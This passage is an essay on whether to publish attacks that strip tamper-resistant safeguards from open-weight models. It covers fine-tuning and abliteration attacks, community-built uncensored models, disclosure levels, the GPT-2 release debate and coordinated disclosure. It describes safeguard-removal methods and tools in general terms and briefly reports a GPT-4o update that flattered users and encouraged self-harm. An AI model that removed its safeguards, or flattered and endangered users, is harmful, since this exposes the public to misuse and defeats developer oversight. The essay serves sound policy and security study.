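# Whether to publish attacks that break tamper-resistant safeguards in open-weight AI models

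## Open-weight safeguards and what an attack paper can disclose

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers adjusted during training, anyone can download, run and change. The weights determine nearly all of the model's abilities and behavior. Some developers try to build protections into them so that the model refuses to help with a biological weapon, for example, or lacks the knowledge to do so. Other researchers look for ways to remove these protections, and they often succeed. They then have to decide whether to publish only the fact that the attack worked, or also the method, the code or the altered model.

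An open-weight model is a set of files. The smaller of the two models that OpenAI released in August 2025 takes up 12.8 gibibytes and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). People often call these models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most developers do not release the training data or the training process, which makes "open-weight" the more accurate term. Access to the weights lets an organisation run the model on its own premises when its data must stay there, and it lets researchers study the model's internals. Mazeika (2024), in the talk *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, credits Meta's Llama models with making possible much of the research on how well language models withstand hostile prompts.

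### Why the safeguard has to sit in the weights

A closed model's weights stay on computers that the developer controls. A filter checks each user's request before the model answers, and a second filter may check the answer before the user receives it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that this arrangement lets a developer update the filters, revoke access, monitor usage, or shut the system down after release.

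A downloaded model runs on the user's own machine, where the developer cannot monitor it. The developer can ship a filter with the weights, but the filter is a separate program, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes it as trivial to disable. Tse and colleagues still think shipped filters are worth having because they prevent accidents and deter the least determined users. Against someone who means harm, the only remaining protection is whatever training has put into the weights. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that once the models are released, attackers could fine-tune them, and the company could neither add protections nor withdraw access.

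Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. A safeguard here is a property trained into the model's weights to prevent harmful use, and tampering is changing the weights or the model's internal activity to remove the safeguard.

### What developers train into the weights

The most common safeguard is refusal training. A language model first learns from text, some of it dangerous, and the developer then trains it on examples of declining harmful requests. This makes the model less likely to reveal dangerous knowledge but does not remove that knowledge. An attacker can reverse the effect by fine-tuning the model, or by abliteration, which means editing the weights to remove refusals without further training. Adam Hadley's *Guardrails Under Test* (Combating Terrorism Center, 2026) reports a pilot that put terrorism-related requests to 27 models. Of all the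 responses, 57 percent were full refusals. Two of the models were community builds with their safety training removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Two models is a small sample, and the 57 percent figure suggests that the models with intact safeguards did not refuse very reliably either.

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. Researchers usually test the model on both the forbidden subject and everything else. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) report that their unprotected model scored 70.5 percent on multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous biology. One existing method for restricting that knowledge lowered the score to 33.2 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, and reduced general knowledge by about two points.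 After a range of fine-tuning attacks, the average score rose back to 60.1 percent, which suggests that most of the knowledge had never been removed. Tse and colleagues draw the same conclusion about unlearning in general, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists reliable unlearning among the things that researchers need to develop. Some developers filter the original training text instead, because knowledge that a model never acquired is harder to restore, but a user can still paste the missing information into the prompt.

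Tamper-resistant training tries to keep a safeguard in place when someone later fine-tunes the model. In one common design, the developer simulates an attack during training by fine-tuning a copy of the model, measures how much the safeguard has weakened, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The developer repeats this cycle many times while checking that the model stays useful. Early examples of tamper-resistant training include TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced, and RepNoise. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make removing them burdensome. An attacker willing to spend a large fraction of the model's original training cost could instead train an unprotected model from scratch.

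Researchers disagree about how much work it takes to break current safeguards. They measure an attack partly in steps, each of which is one small adjustment of the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while other teams find that state-of-the-art defences withstand several hundred steps. They add that even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. If computing is that cheap, much of the protection must come from attackers lacking the right data or not knowing how to set up the attack. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether data is a real bottleneck. This matters for publication because a paper can give away both data and know-how.

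### Three attacker tiers

Would-be attackers can be grouped into three tiers by skill and resources. Expert teams can devise an attack that nobody has described. Competent fine-tuners could not invent such an attack, but they have trained models before, can rent the hardware, and can follow a paper. Tool users can only run something finished, such as a program they install or a model they download and prompt.

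Published schemes divide the population more finely. Tse and colleagues use four groups: ordinary users who rely on off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with the resources of a model developer. Zhang uses five levels of technical sophistication, whose labels can mislead. Zhang calls anyone who can alter a model's weights an "expert", including every competent fine-tuner, and calls people who find new methods "pioneers".

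Money, as well as skill, limits who can misuse open-weight models. Tse and colleagues note that the largest ones need substantial computing power to run, let alone fine-tune, which for now concentrates the risk among well-funded actors. Hadley, in the Combating Terrorism Center article, considers this a logistical barrier that disappears once someone with the means runs a model stripped of its safeguards as an online service.

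The tiers are also connected, because a tool user doesn't have to perform a difficult modification if a more capable group performs it once and uploads the result. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) shows this division of labour on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Between January 2024 and March 2026, the firm found at least 1,055 accounts producing models with their refusals removed and at least 1,011 accounts repackaging such models into compressed forms that run on ordinary computers. Only 24 percent of the producers did both. The firm also found 1,643 applications built on or recommending these models. It classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious, but this figure is rough because an AI model did the classifying and no human checked a sample. Most of the people involved may intend no harm, but the models they share are also available to people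 who do.

### Five levels of disclosure

Researchers have more options than publishing an attack or withholding it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, distinguish basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools, and observe that each helps different people. For attacks on safeguards, five levels of disclosure cover most of the decisions researchers face.

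1. The researchers announce that a named safeguard fails. This gives no tier a new ability. It does give expert teams a reason to look, which Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, call an attention hazard. Anyone who was relying on the safeguard learns at this level that they should stop.

2. The researchers add the general idea and the cost: the attack was a form of fine-tuning, say, and took an afternoon and a small sum. This newly enables expert teams, who can work out the rest and now know which direction to take. The price is useful information in itself, because a member of a criminal group may have to persuade a superior that the effort will pay.

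3. The researchers publish the full recipe, meaning the data, settings and procedure needed to repeat the attack. Competent fine-tuners can now carry it out. So can an independent laboratory that wants to check whether the result is true.

4. The researchers release working code. Strong readers gain little, since they could have rebuilt it from the recipe. The newly enabled are the weaker members of the competent tier, who would have got stuck on the rebuilding, and perhaps a few persistent tool users. They still need suitable hardware and some ability to fix what breaks.

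5. Somebody releases an altered model or a one-command tool. Tool users can now do what the expert team did. An altered model is one stripped copy of one system, whereas a tool can also work on models that do not exist yet. When a one-command tool for removing refusals appeared in late 2025, the number of producers that 10a Labs counted rose from about 640 to over 1,055 within months. That is a running total, which would have grown somewhat anyway.

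Researchers control the level of disclosure only in their own release. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that a publication without code often prompts further work that lowers the barriers, so others may turn a recipe into a tool. Researchers choose the timing and audience separately. In coordinated disclosure, they tell the maker of a flawed system first and publish after an agreed time for repair. In a gated release, they give the material only to approved applicants.

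Developers who attack their own models must also decide what to disclose. Before releasing two open-weight models in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned versions of the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It reported that these versions stayed below its threshold for high risk, but it did not release them.

### No recall and no patch

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with OpenAI's larger open-weight model, which had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. If that model had behaved the same way, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it but would have had no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies.

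A developer can train a sturdier version and offer it for download, but Tse and colleagues note that such an update works only if downstream users adopt it. An honest business might do so, but an attacker has every reason to keep the old file because it has the known weakness. A repair therefore protects later models but not existing copies.

Removing files from public sites does not change this much. 10a Labs found that other accounts had repackaged each stripped model 2.4 times on average. An account that had published 936 repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face after the firm had collected its data, but copies of those models remained in circulation. Ovadya and Whittlestone call the general pattern the access ratchet, in which nobody can readily make a capability hard to use again once it has become easy. Old models do lose their appeal as better ones appear, but nobody can control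 when that happens.

A warning about a weak safeguard can still change what a developer does before its next release. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, first let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access, and published the full weights only after its safety evaluations were complete. A developer who learns that a safeguard fails while only vetted partners have access can hold the weights back.

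### The case for publishing and the case for holding back

Supporters of publication argue that a developer who believes a safeguard survives thousands of steps of fine-tuning may release a model it would otherwise have kept closed, and that a regulator may accept the release for the same reason. If the safeguard actually fails after a few hundred steps, both have acted on false assurance. The field found the discrepancy through outside attacks, and Tse and colleagues warn that the usual evaluations can lead reviewers to overrate a safeguard's durability. If researchers announce only that a safeguard failed, its designers cannot check the claim, and nobody can use the attack to test the next design. Hadley, in the Combating Terrorism Center article, wants developers to try to remove their own models' protections and publish the results, and knew of no major open-weight release that had come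 with such a test. OpenAI's exercise comes close, but it measured how dangerous a tampered model became rather than how hard the safeguard was to remove.

People who favor withholding attack details argue that expert teams hardly need the paper, so a recipe helps most those who could not have written it. Once one competent reader follows the recipe and uploads the result, people who can only use ready-made tools have it too. Defenders benefit later, when they build the next model, but the attack works immediately on every copy already downloaded.

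The usual reply is that the lower tiers are already well supplied. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original stripped models on Hugging Face alone, so one more paper may add very little. That reply looks strong for ordinary refusal training. It is weaker when a developer has removed dangerous knowledge from a model and protected the model against having it restored, because stripping out refusals does not by itself bring the knowledge back, and a method that does could be rare. Another argument against secrecy, made by Ovadya and Whittlestone, is that restricting research leaves a few groups with disproportionate control over how the technology develops.

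The two positions disagree most directly over publishing the recipe. The recipe is the least detail that lets other laboratories check the attack for themselves, and also the least that lets people who could never have devised the attack carry it out.

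## The GPT-2 debate and the theory of when publication helps defenders

The disagreement about recipes is older than tamper-resistant training. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), and declined to release it. Critics used arguments from computer security to oppose the decision. In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe examined those arguments and developed a general theory of when publishing dangerous research helps defenders more than attackers.

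### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text, and the model could continue a user's opening lines for a page or more, sometimes convincingly. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI wrote that people might use such a model to produce misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model's weights, training data and training code.

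OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an "experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a computer security term for coordinated disclosure. It admitted that other groups could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what such models would mean.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. The company released a model with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full version in November. Between stages it monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and it gave four research institutions early access to the larger models. One of these, Cornell University, tested how readily people believed the generated text, and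 another, the Middlebury Institute, studied how extremists might use it.

Some researchers saw the decision as a smart precaution and others as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The more useful criticism came from people who took the danger seriously and thought secrecy would make it worse.

### Critics borrow from computer security

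A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that defenders have had no time to prepare for. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) thought that releasing GPT-2 without warning would resemble such an attack, and that a delay of a couple of months gave everyone some time to prepare. But Howard estimated that reproducing the model would cost roughly $100,000. A government running a disinformation campaign could easily afford that, while many of the small organisations that might build defences could not. Howard declined to say which consideration mattered more.

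Hugh Zhang argued for releasing GPT-2 in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), because fakes lose most of their power once people know how easy they are to make. He argued that Photoshop did little lasting damage because everyone has heard of it. A reply in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, disputed the comparison, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate.

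Zhang's argument gives little support for publishing an attack that breaks a safeguard against biological weapons. Public awareness doesn't protect anyone from a pathogen, as Zhang accepted. He put engineered viruses in a separate class of "destructive" technologies, for which he thought heavy restrictions on access and knowledge were the only protection. So his argument, one of the best-known pleas for openness in the GPT-2 debate, supports caution about publishing attacks on the most serious safeguards in open-weight models.

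Rowan Zellers made an argument that applies better to attacks on safeguards. Zellers's team at the University of Washington had built Grover, a model that can both write and detect fake news. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019), Zellers argued that defenders of news sites would need a strong generator to practise on, just as computer security researchers study the attacks an adversary might use. The largest Grover model had cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary could train its own. Even so, the team at first shared that model only with research groups that applied, and gave it to more than 30. Zellers wanted the field to discourage people from releasing attacks before defences existed.

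Two master's students at Brown University then tested the premise behind the delay. Although they had no earlier experience of language modelling, they trained their own version of the full model and put it online in August 2019. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued the computing at about $50,000 and concluded that an overwhelming number of interested parties could do the same. But they started from code that the Grover team had published and reused much of it, including the settings. This supports the case for delay, since replication was easy for them partly because somebody else had already released working code.

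People who could copy the model also didn't always publish it. In August, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that it knew of no public release at full size. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to release a copy but changed his mind after talking with other researchers. In *Addendum*, he reasoned that even a weaker copy might save someone a lot of computing in making a stronger one.

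### How the staged release ended

By November other organisations had released larger language models, and OpenAI published the full weights. OpenAI reported that people in Cornell's survey gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, so the extra risk looked small. The company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also released a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the largest model's output. OpenAI considered that too inaccurate to rely on alone and acknowledged that releasing the detector would help people trying to evade it.

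The lack of observed misuse is limited evidence for either side. OpenAI could monitor public forums but not intelligence services or careful criminals. The people it did see discussing misuse showed little technical understanding, and Solaiman and colleagues attribute their interest to press coverage of the announcement. If so, this was a case of Ovadya and Whittlestone's attention hazard. If nobody misused the smaller models, the reason could be either that the models were not very dangerous or that the delay kept the better version from the people who would have misused it.

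Solaiman and colleagues came to believe that staged release mainly affects attackers of low and middling skill. They also adopted the critics' language, writing that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released smaller versions, so motivated people could replicate the rest. But they worried about easy-to-use interfaces, which they compared to an app for making deepfakes and a simple program for flooding websites with traffic. Both had made attacks possible for people with no skill.

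Five years later, Jack Clark, who had worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI, revisited the decision in *Import AI 375* and described the original claims about safety and policy as very confident (Clark, 2024). *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Clark's view that well-founded forecasts of harm eventually come true, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely. Willison adds that training a model of GPT-2's class cost around $20 in 2024. Five years earlier, a cost of about $50,000 had been a barrier.

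### What a publication gives attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether disclosing a piece of research will, on balance, increase or reduce the harm it could cause. They deliberately leave out the other benefits of open science, such as faster progress and public scrutiny of laboratories. A finding that disclosure would increase harm therefore counts against publishing but does not settle the question.

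They begin with what they call counterfactual possession, the possibility that attackers would get the knowledge without the paper, either by discovering it independently or from other attackers. For expert teams, a paper may only save time. Whether less skilled people would get the attack without the paper probably depends on how many users dislike the safeguard. Plenty of hobbyists want a model that never refuses, and they share what they make. Far fewer need the virology knowledge a model is missing, so a method for restoring it could stay rare for much longer.

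Researchers often also argue that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want them to set this argument aside and ask what choice they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise every team that finds an attack can justify publishing it by saying that another team will, and the prediction comes true because they all act on it. Some groups replicated GPT-2 and withheld their copies, which shows that a field can hold back for a while, but the release of OpenGPT-2 shows that one dissenting group is enough to end the restraint.

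The harm from publishing an attack also depends on how well attackers can understand and apply what they read, and on what else they need. Competent fine-tuners can use a paper on fine-tuning attacks, but most people who rely on ready-made tools will never read one. Someone writing scam emails has nearly everything they need once the model stops refusing, whereas making a biological weapon still requires materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

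Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers. The Grover team found that when they filtered the model's articles through their own detector, the ones that passed were harder to catch. Similarly, a paper that explains which attacks a developer simulated during tamper-resistant training also shows an attacker which ones the developer left out.

Together these factors mean that a publication most helps people who can apply it but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and its position depends on what the researchers release. A new scientific idea most helps strong groups that narrowly missed it, while code most helps weaker ones. In the extreme case, the knowledge takes almost no skill to apply, and the zone widens to include nearly everyone. They call this the "script kiddie" case, after the security term for people who run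 programs written by others. A one-command tool for removing a safeguard fits this case.

### What it gives defenders

Defenders, too, may already know about the weakness a paper describes. Developers have known for years that fine-tuning can remove refusals, so demonstrating it on another model teaches few of them anything new. They learn more when an attack breaks a safeguard that its designers had reported was robust.

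The defenders in this case are mostly specialists who design safeguards, and they can understand a technical paper at least as well as any attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how many more people will work on a solution after the disclosure, which is hard to predict for safeguards. A published break might attract researchers to the problem or persuade them that it is hopeless.

Whether publication helps defenders also depends on whether an effective solution exists. A flaw may be superficial or fundamental to the system. Casper and colleagues judge that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, which suggests a fundamental weakness. In that case, defenders can make an attack harder but cannot rule it out. Detection can sometimes make up for this by deterring attackers, but it can't do much against someone working on a private machine.

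Finally, a solution has to reach the systems that need it. A company can protect every visitor to its website by changing the code once, but other fixes require thousands of people to act, and some will not bother. No repair reaches downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so an attack on its safeguard rates close to the worst possible on this factor.

The other factors matter more when the possible harm is larger. A method for restoring a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses deserves far more care than a method for making it swear, even if the two score the same on every other factor. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest comparing several forms of release before choosing one, and note that researchers can make a publication favour defenders more by preparing protective tools to go with it.

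### Where the software analogy breaks down

These factors explain why software researchers generally favour disclosure. A software maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs then update themselves. Attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, because new flaws keep appearing in software and finding one is easier than making a scientific discovery.

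Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a case from 2003, when the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and people would have had to change locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Publication helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

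Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI research to resemble software less than AI researchers assume, mainly because misuse of AI so often exploits social habits. Criminals once imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone and got a company to send them money. They exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which no patch will remove. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security.

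That reasoning doesn't fully apply to safeguards. Safeguards are technical, and a published break helps defenders much more than a centrifuge design does because they can use it directly to test the next safeguard. The problem is almost entirely with the copies already released. Blaze's locks are the closest comparison, but they make publication look safer than it is for open-weight models. A landlord who read about the flaw had good reason to change the locks, whereas the person holding a vulnerable model may be the attacker.

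Jeff Kaufman, who moved from software to biosecurity, describes a similar divide in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (2023). Software companies can fix their products, programmers can avoid repeating a mistake, and users have fairly easy ways to protect themselves. Biology has no vendor, and a specific fix can take years. Open-weight AI lies between the two. It has a vendor, but the vendor can fix only its next model, and the people at risk from a misused model are mostly not its users.

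### How far the case against secrecy holds

Security researchers use "security through obscurity" to disparage any protection that works only while attackers don't know its flaws. Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, contrasts this view with the military slogan "loose lips sink ships" and asks when each is right. As Shevlane and Dafoe summarise Swire's answer, openness suits software because its flaws are hard to hide and outside programmers help to repair them, whereas an army gains nothing by publishing a map of its minefields.

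The first argument against secrecy is that it doesn't last. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). AI may be making secrets even harder to keep for long. In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026), Kaufman recounts how Hyunwoo Kim reported a flaw in the Linux operating system and Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported the same flaw nine hours later. A third person noticed the public fix, realised what it was for, and made the flaw public. This is only one case, and it involves software that many groups now scan with AI. Fewer groups may look for attacks on safeguards, but there is no obvious reason why AI agents could not search for them too.

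Keeping an attack secret for a short time can still help, though for a different reason than in software. A software researcher who waits 90 days expects a patch by then, but the copies of an open-weight model already in circulation will still be vulnerable. In the meantime, fewer people can use the attack, and developers may be able to change a model they have not yet released. These benefits are very small if someone else rediscovers the attack within a week.

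A second objection to secrecy is that it creates false confidence. Kaufman makes this point about software embargoes, which can leave the few people who know about a flaw feeling that there is no hurry. With a safeguard, the developer and the regulator are the ones who could become overconfident. Both could follow the rule behind the slogan and treat the safeguard as if attackers already knew its weaknesses, without anyone publishing the attack method. Announcing that a competent team broke the safeguard, and roughly what it cost, would correct most of the overconfidence.

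An announcement without code would not correct all of this, because readers have to believe it. Hugh Zhang warned in The Gradient that some researchers will lie and that nobody can tell which ones without code. With safeguards, honest mistakes are the more likely problem, since results already vary a great deal between laboratories. Developers could abandon a sound defence after a mistaken report of a break, just as they could adopt a weak one after a mistaken report of robustness.

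The charge that secrecy slows defenders has the best historical support. Bruce Schneier recalls in *On Securing Potentially Dangerous Virology Research* that early software researchers reported flaws quietly, and companies often ignored them because there was no public pressure to fix them. Frustrated researchers then began publishing the flaws. Developers of open-weight models might behave the same way, and publicly announcing that a safeguard failed would put pressure on them whether or not the attack code was released. But to know what to fix, designers also need someone to give them the attack.

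Researchers could share an attack privately with the groups designing these safeguards, since there are probably few enough of them to contact. Private sharing had drawbacks in the GPT-2 period, however. Solaiman and colleagues had to negotiate each sharing agreement in detail, and they recognised that every added partner made a leak more likely. Zellers wrote in The Gradient that vetting applicants was slow and that he disliked his team having made up the rules alone. Small laboratories without connections are likely to lose most under such arrangements, as Howard feared they would when OpenAI withheld the model.

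The argument against relying on secrecy is good advice for anyone deciding whether to trust a safeguard. It is a much weaker reason to publish a working attack on a model that people have already downloaded, because openness gained its reputation in computer security, where fixes reach most of the systems at risk.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers discover an attack on a safeguard in a popular open-weight model. Ten expert teams can already break the safeguard. Another 1,000 people could break it if they had working code, and 100,000 more could if they had a tool that runs with one command. If the researchers stay silent, someone else will discover the attack in six months and make it just as available. These numbers are invented.

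One attacker-month is one person having the attack one month earlier than they otherwise would. The ten expert teams add no attacker-months because they already have the attack.

| What the researchers release | People newly able to attack | Attacker-months added over six months | Attacker-months added if an older public tool already works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| One-command tool | 101,000 | 606,000 | 0 |

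The tool adds 101 times as much as the code. That ratio comes entirely from the guesses about how many people can use each release. Changing the six months allowed for rediscovery would scale both figures equally, so it would not affect the ratio.

If an older public tool already breaks the safeguard, everyone in the example could have used it, and both figures fall to zero. Heretic, a one-command program for removing refusals, already breaks much of ordinary refusal training. But the figures are zero only if the older tool breaks the same safeguard.

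The figure for code also assumes that nobody builds on the code. If a stranger turned it into a tool after two months, 100,000 people would have the attack for the remaining four, and the original release would lead to 406,000 attacker-months instead of 6,000. That is about two thirds of the effect of the researchers releasing a tool themselves.

Shevlane and Dafoe want each team to stop assuming that other researchers will publish, so they would object to the six-month figure, which depends on that assumption. If the whole field held back and the attack took two years to resurface, the code would add 24,000 attacker-months and the tool would add 2,424,000.

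The calculation also doesn't measure harm. Most people who can break a safeguard don't want to hurt anyone. If one in 10,000 did, the original figures would fall to 0.6 attacker-months for the code and 60.6 for the tool, though the true share may well differ between people who can follow code and people who can only run a program. Whether about 60 months of access for malicious people is tolerable depends on what the model can help them do.

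This calculation omits the benefit to defenders. Including it would require estimating how much sooner publication would lead to a better safeguard in the next model, and how many attackers that safeguard would stop. Expert defenders can run the code as it stands, so they would probably get most of that benefit without the tool. A tool might still save time for a busy evaluator with dozens of models to check, but that saving would have to justify the other 600,000 attacker-months.

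## Coordinated disclosure and what AI security researchers do

In the worked example, researchers released an attack to everyone on the same day. In coordinated disclosure, researchers tell the maker first. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has organised such disclosures since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. The procedure is designed around the maker repairing the flaw. The maker of an open-weight model can't repair copies it has already released, but some of the steps still work.

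### The procedure step by step

CERT/CC divides the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation, repair, public announcement and deployment of the repair.

Finding flaws is simpler in an open-weight model than in an online service, because the researcher runs the model on a private machine, where testing can't disturb other users. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) write in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* that security researchers generally don't need consent to test software that runs locally, even if the testing breaks a licence agreement. But the developer can't detect these tests and learns the results only if somebody reports them. USENIX, which runs a leading computer security conference, expects researchers to report a flaw as soon as they find it, because an attacker may find it independently.

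The researcher then reports the flaw to the maker, but an open-weight model may have several makers. One company trained the model, a university team may have added the safeguard, other businesses sell products built on fine-tuned versions, and a site such as Hugging Face distributes the files. The designers of an experimental safeguard are probably the most useful people to tell, and the researchers who attacked TAR and RepNoise were in contact with the designers of both.

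To validate the report, the maker tries to reproduce the attack. That takes the full recipe, so even a private report gives someone else the recipe. Open weights make the check easier. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI* that users of an online AI service often can't tell which version they are using, and that a flaw may be impossible to reproduce once the company has changed something. A downloaded file doesn't change, so anyone with the recipe can test it on the exact model the researcher attacked.

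The software procedure starts to fail during the repair period. Lent and colleagues point out that a flaw in a model may be built in too deeply to patch, or may need retraining that costs too much, so the maker can only advise users on living with the risk. Their example is LAION-5B, a large public dataset in which researchers found images of child sexual abuse. Its creators took it offline, but developers had already trained models on it, and each then had to choose between retraining and accepting the risk.

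Delaying publication of an attack on an open-weight safeguard has to serve some purpose other than allowing time for a patch. During the delay, the developer can change its next model, correct what it has said about the current one, and warn businesses that rely on it. Designers of other safeguards can check whether the attack works on theirs. These benefits are real, but they don't give the researcher a clear point at which to publish. A researcher who finds a software vulnerability can publish once the patch is out. The nearest equivalent here is the release of the developer's next model, which could be a year away and may not fix the problem.

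In software, the maker and the researcher ideally announce a flaw together, along with instructions for fixing it. Users still have to apply the fix quickly. Lent and colleagues cite a finding by the security company Rapid7 that attackers used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. For an open-weight model, a joint announcement would be useful mainly because the developer could confirm that the attack worked, which would let readers believe the result without seeing how to carry out the attack.

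Deployment, the last phase, would mean persuading people to move to a sturdier model, which attackers won't do.

### When there is no maker to tell

Lent and colleagues retell a thought experiment about a medical device implanted in many patients. Researchers find a serious flaw, but the manufacturer has gone out of business, so nobody can repair the device. One moral theory favours telling the patients, because they have a right to decide about their own bodies, while another favours silence, because the news would only frighten them.

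Real cases of this kind led to the creation of computer emergency response teams, which receive reports and work out who needs to know. If researchers can't find a way to contact the maker and expect criminals to exploit the flaw once it becomes public, they may tell only such a team or a small trusted group. USENIX also recommends contacting organisations such as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, when a flaw is widespread or fixing it involves many parties.

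A small group can publish an open-weight model and stop maintaining it, and a popular model has many descendants that may share its weaknesses. In either case, an emergency response team could confirm that an attack works, warn the hosting sites and the largest users, and share the method with people building defences, which is most of what a developer could do about an existing release.

Existing teams that coordinate disclosure have little experience with AI flaws. Longpre and colleagues count only two entries related to machine learning in CVE, the main public catalogue of software flaws, although the coordinators CERT/CC and CISA have begun to take on AI cases. Longpre and colleagues also found that AI researchers knew little about such coordinators.

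### How AI companies receive reports

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36 percent had no public channel for reporting a flaw, and only 18 percent mentioned AI flaws specifically. Among companies that provide models, only 8 percent lacked a channel, and 48 percent mentioned AI flaws or listed AI products as open to testing.

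A company with a reporting channel may not want this kind of report. Piao and colleagues have no category for removing a safeguard by fine-tuning. The closest is jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer a forbidden request through clever prompting. Policies mentioned jailbreaks 11 times but listed them as eligible only three times. Google excluded them because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and preventing all of them may be infeasible. OpenAI excluded some AI flaws because they "cannot be fixed directly".

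Google's first reason makes sense for an ordinary security programme, which is meant to keep people out of each other's data and accounts. Someone who strips the safeguard from a downloaded model hasn't broken into anything. The possible victims are outside the system, so a policy designed for break-ins will tend not to cover them.

Some companies handle this through a separate channel, such as Google's for abuse risks. Piao and colleagues place Google, Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face among the nine companies most open to AI reports. They studied written policies, so their findings don't show how companies treat the reports they get. The policies are also changing quickly, and the researchers counted 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025.

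Longpre and colleagues want the reporting of AI flaws to depend less on each company's rules. They compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including several AI developers. Three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Researchers who found a flaw affecting several companies had to fill in a different form for each, and there was little evidence that companies passed reports on to their competitors.

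Their remedy, FLARE-AI, is a single form that produces a standard report and can send it to many recipients at once. The person reporting chooses the recipients, who may be developers, government agencies, coordinators or public databases. Following an earlier proposal by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), the form accepts every kind of flaw, whether or not it has caused harm, so people can report a broken safeguard without having to argue that it is a security flaw. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly recommends that coordination centres label reports by model, so that Meta, for example, could subscribe to everything labelled "Llama 3.3".

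This would help a researcher who doesn't know whom to tell, but sending a working recipe to dozens of organisations is risky. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. Their system doesn't store reports by default, but it can't control what recipients do with them. A researcher could send the result to everyone on the list and the recipe only to the people who need to reproduce it. The system also doesn't yet address flaws that spread to a model's descendants through fine-tuning, which Longpre and colleagues leave for future work. They tested early versions of the form with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

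They and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* both call for safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. Piao and colleagues found such a promise in 67 percent of the policies that mention AI flaws and in 18 percent of the others.

### What 80 papers said about disclosure

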